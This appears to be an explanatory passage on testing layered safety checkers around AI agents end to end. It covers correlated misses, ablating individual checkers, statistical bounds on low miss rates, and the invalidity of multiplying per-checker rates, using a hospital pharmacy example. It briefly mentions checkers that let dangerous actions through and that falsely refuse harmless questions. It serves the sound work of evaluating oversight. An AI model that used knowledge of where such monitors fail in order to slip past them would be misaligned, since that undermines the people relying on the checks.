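Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, still considers it an open question whether the safeguards around AI agents fail independently enough to give real assurance. Developers can avoid the question for a particular system by sending bad cases through the whole stack and counting how many reach the user. That count includes the effects of correlated misses, edits between checks, lost messages and timeouts, which each checker's own miss rate leaves out.

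The hospital's test would use the same models, documents, module order and time limits as the live service, with pharmacists as judges. It would also need to include harmless questions, because testing the checkers separately can underestimate false refusals too.

Running the test again with one checker removed shows what that checker contributes. If no more bad answers get through without the tone checker, that checker adds nothing to safety on those cases, however well it scored alone. It may still be worth keeping for patients' comfort. Any change to a model or to the order of the modules requires a new test.

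The main difficulty in measuring a low miss rate is getting enough bad cases. If a stack misses none of n bad cases, its true miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 bad cases with no misses, and showing one below 0.001% takes about 300,000. Yang's full stack of rules and four judges missed 2 of the 560 dangerous actions, which is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.04% to 1.3%.

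A few hundred cases are enough to show that each of three checkers misses about 10% of bad answers. Multiplying those rates gives a combined miss rate of 0.1% without further testing, but the calculation is valid only if the checkers fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify that assumption at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical software. A hospital that has tested 300 bad answers and found no misses can reasonably claim a miss rate below 1%, but it can't use multiplication to claim a much lower one.
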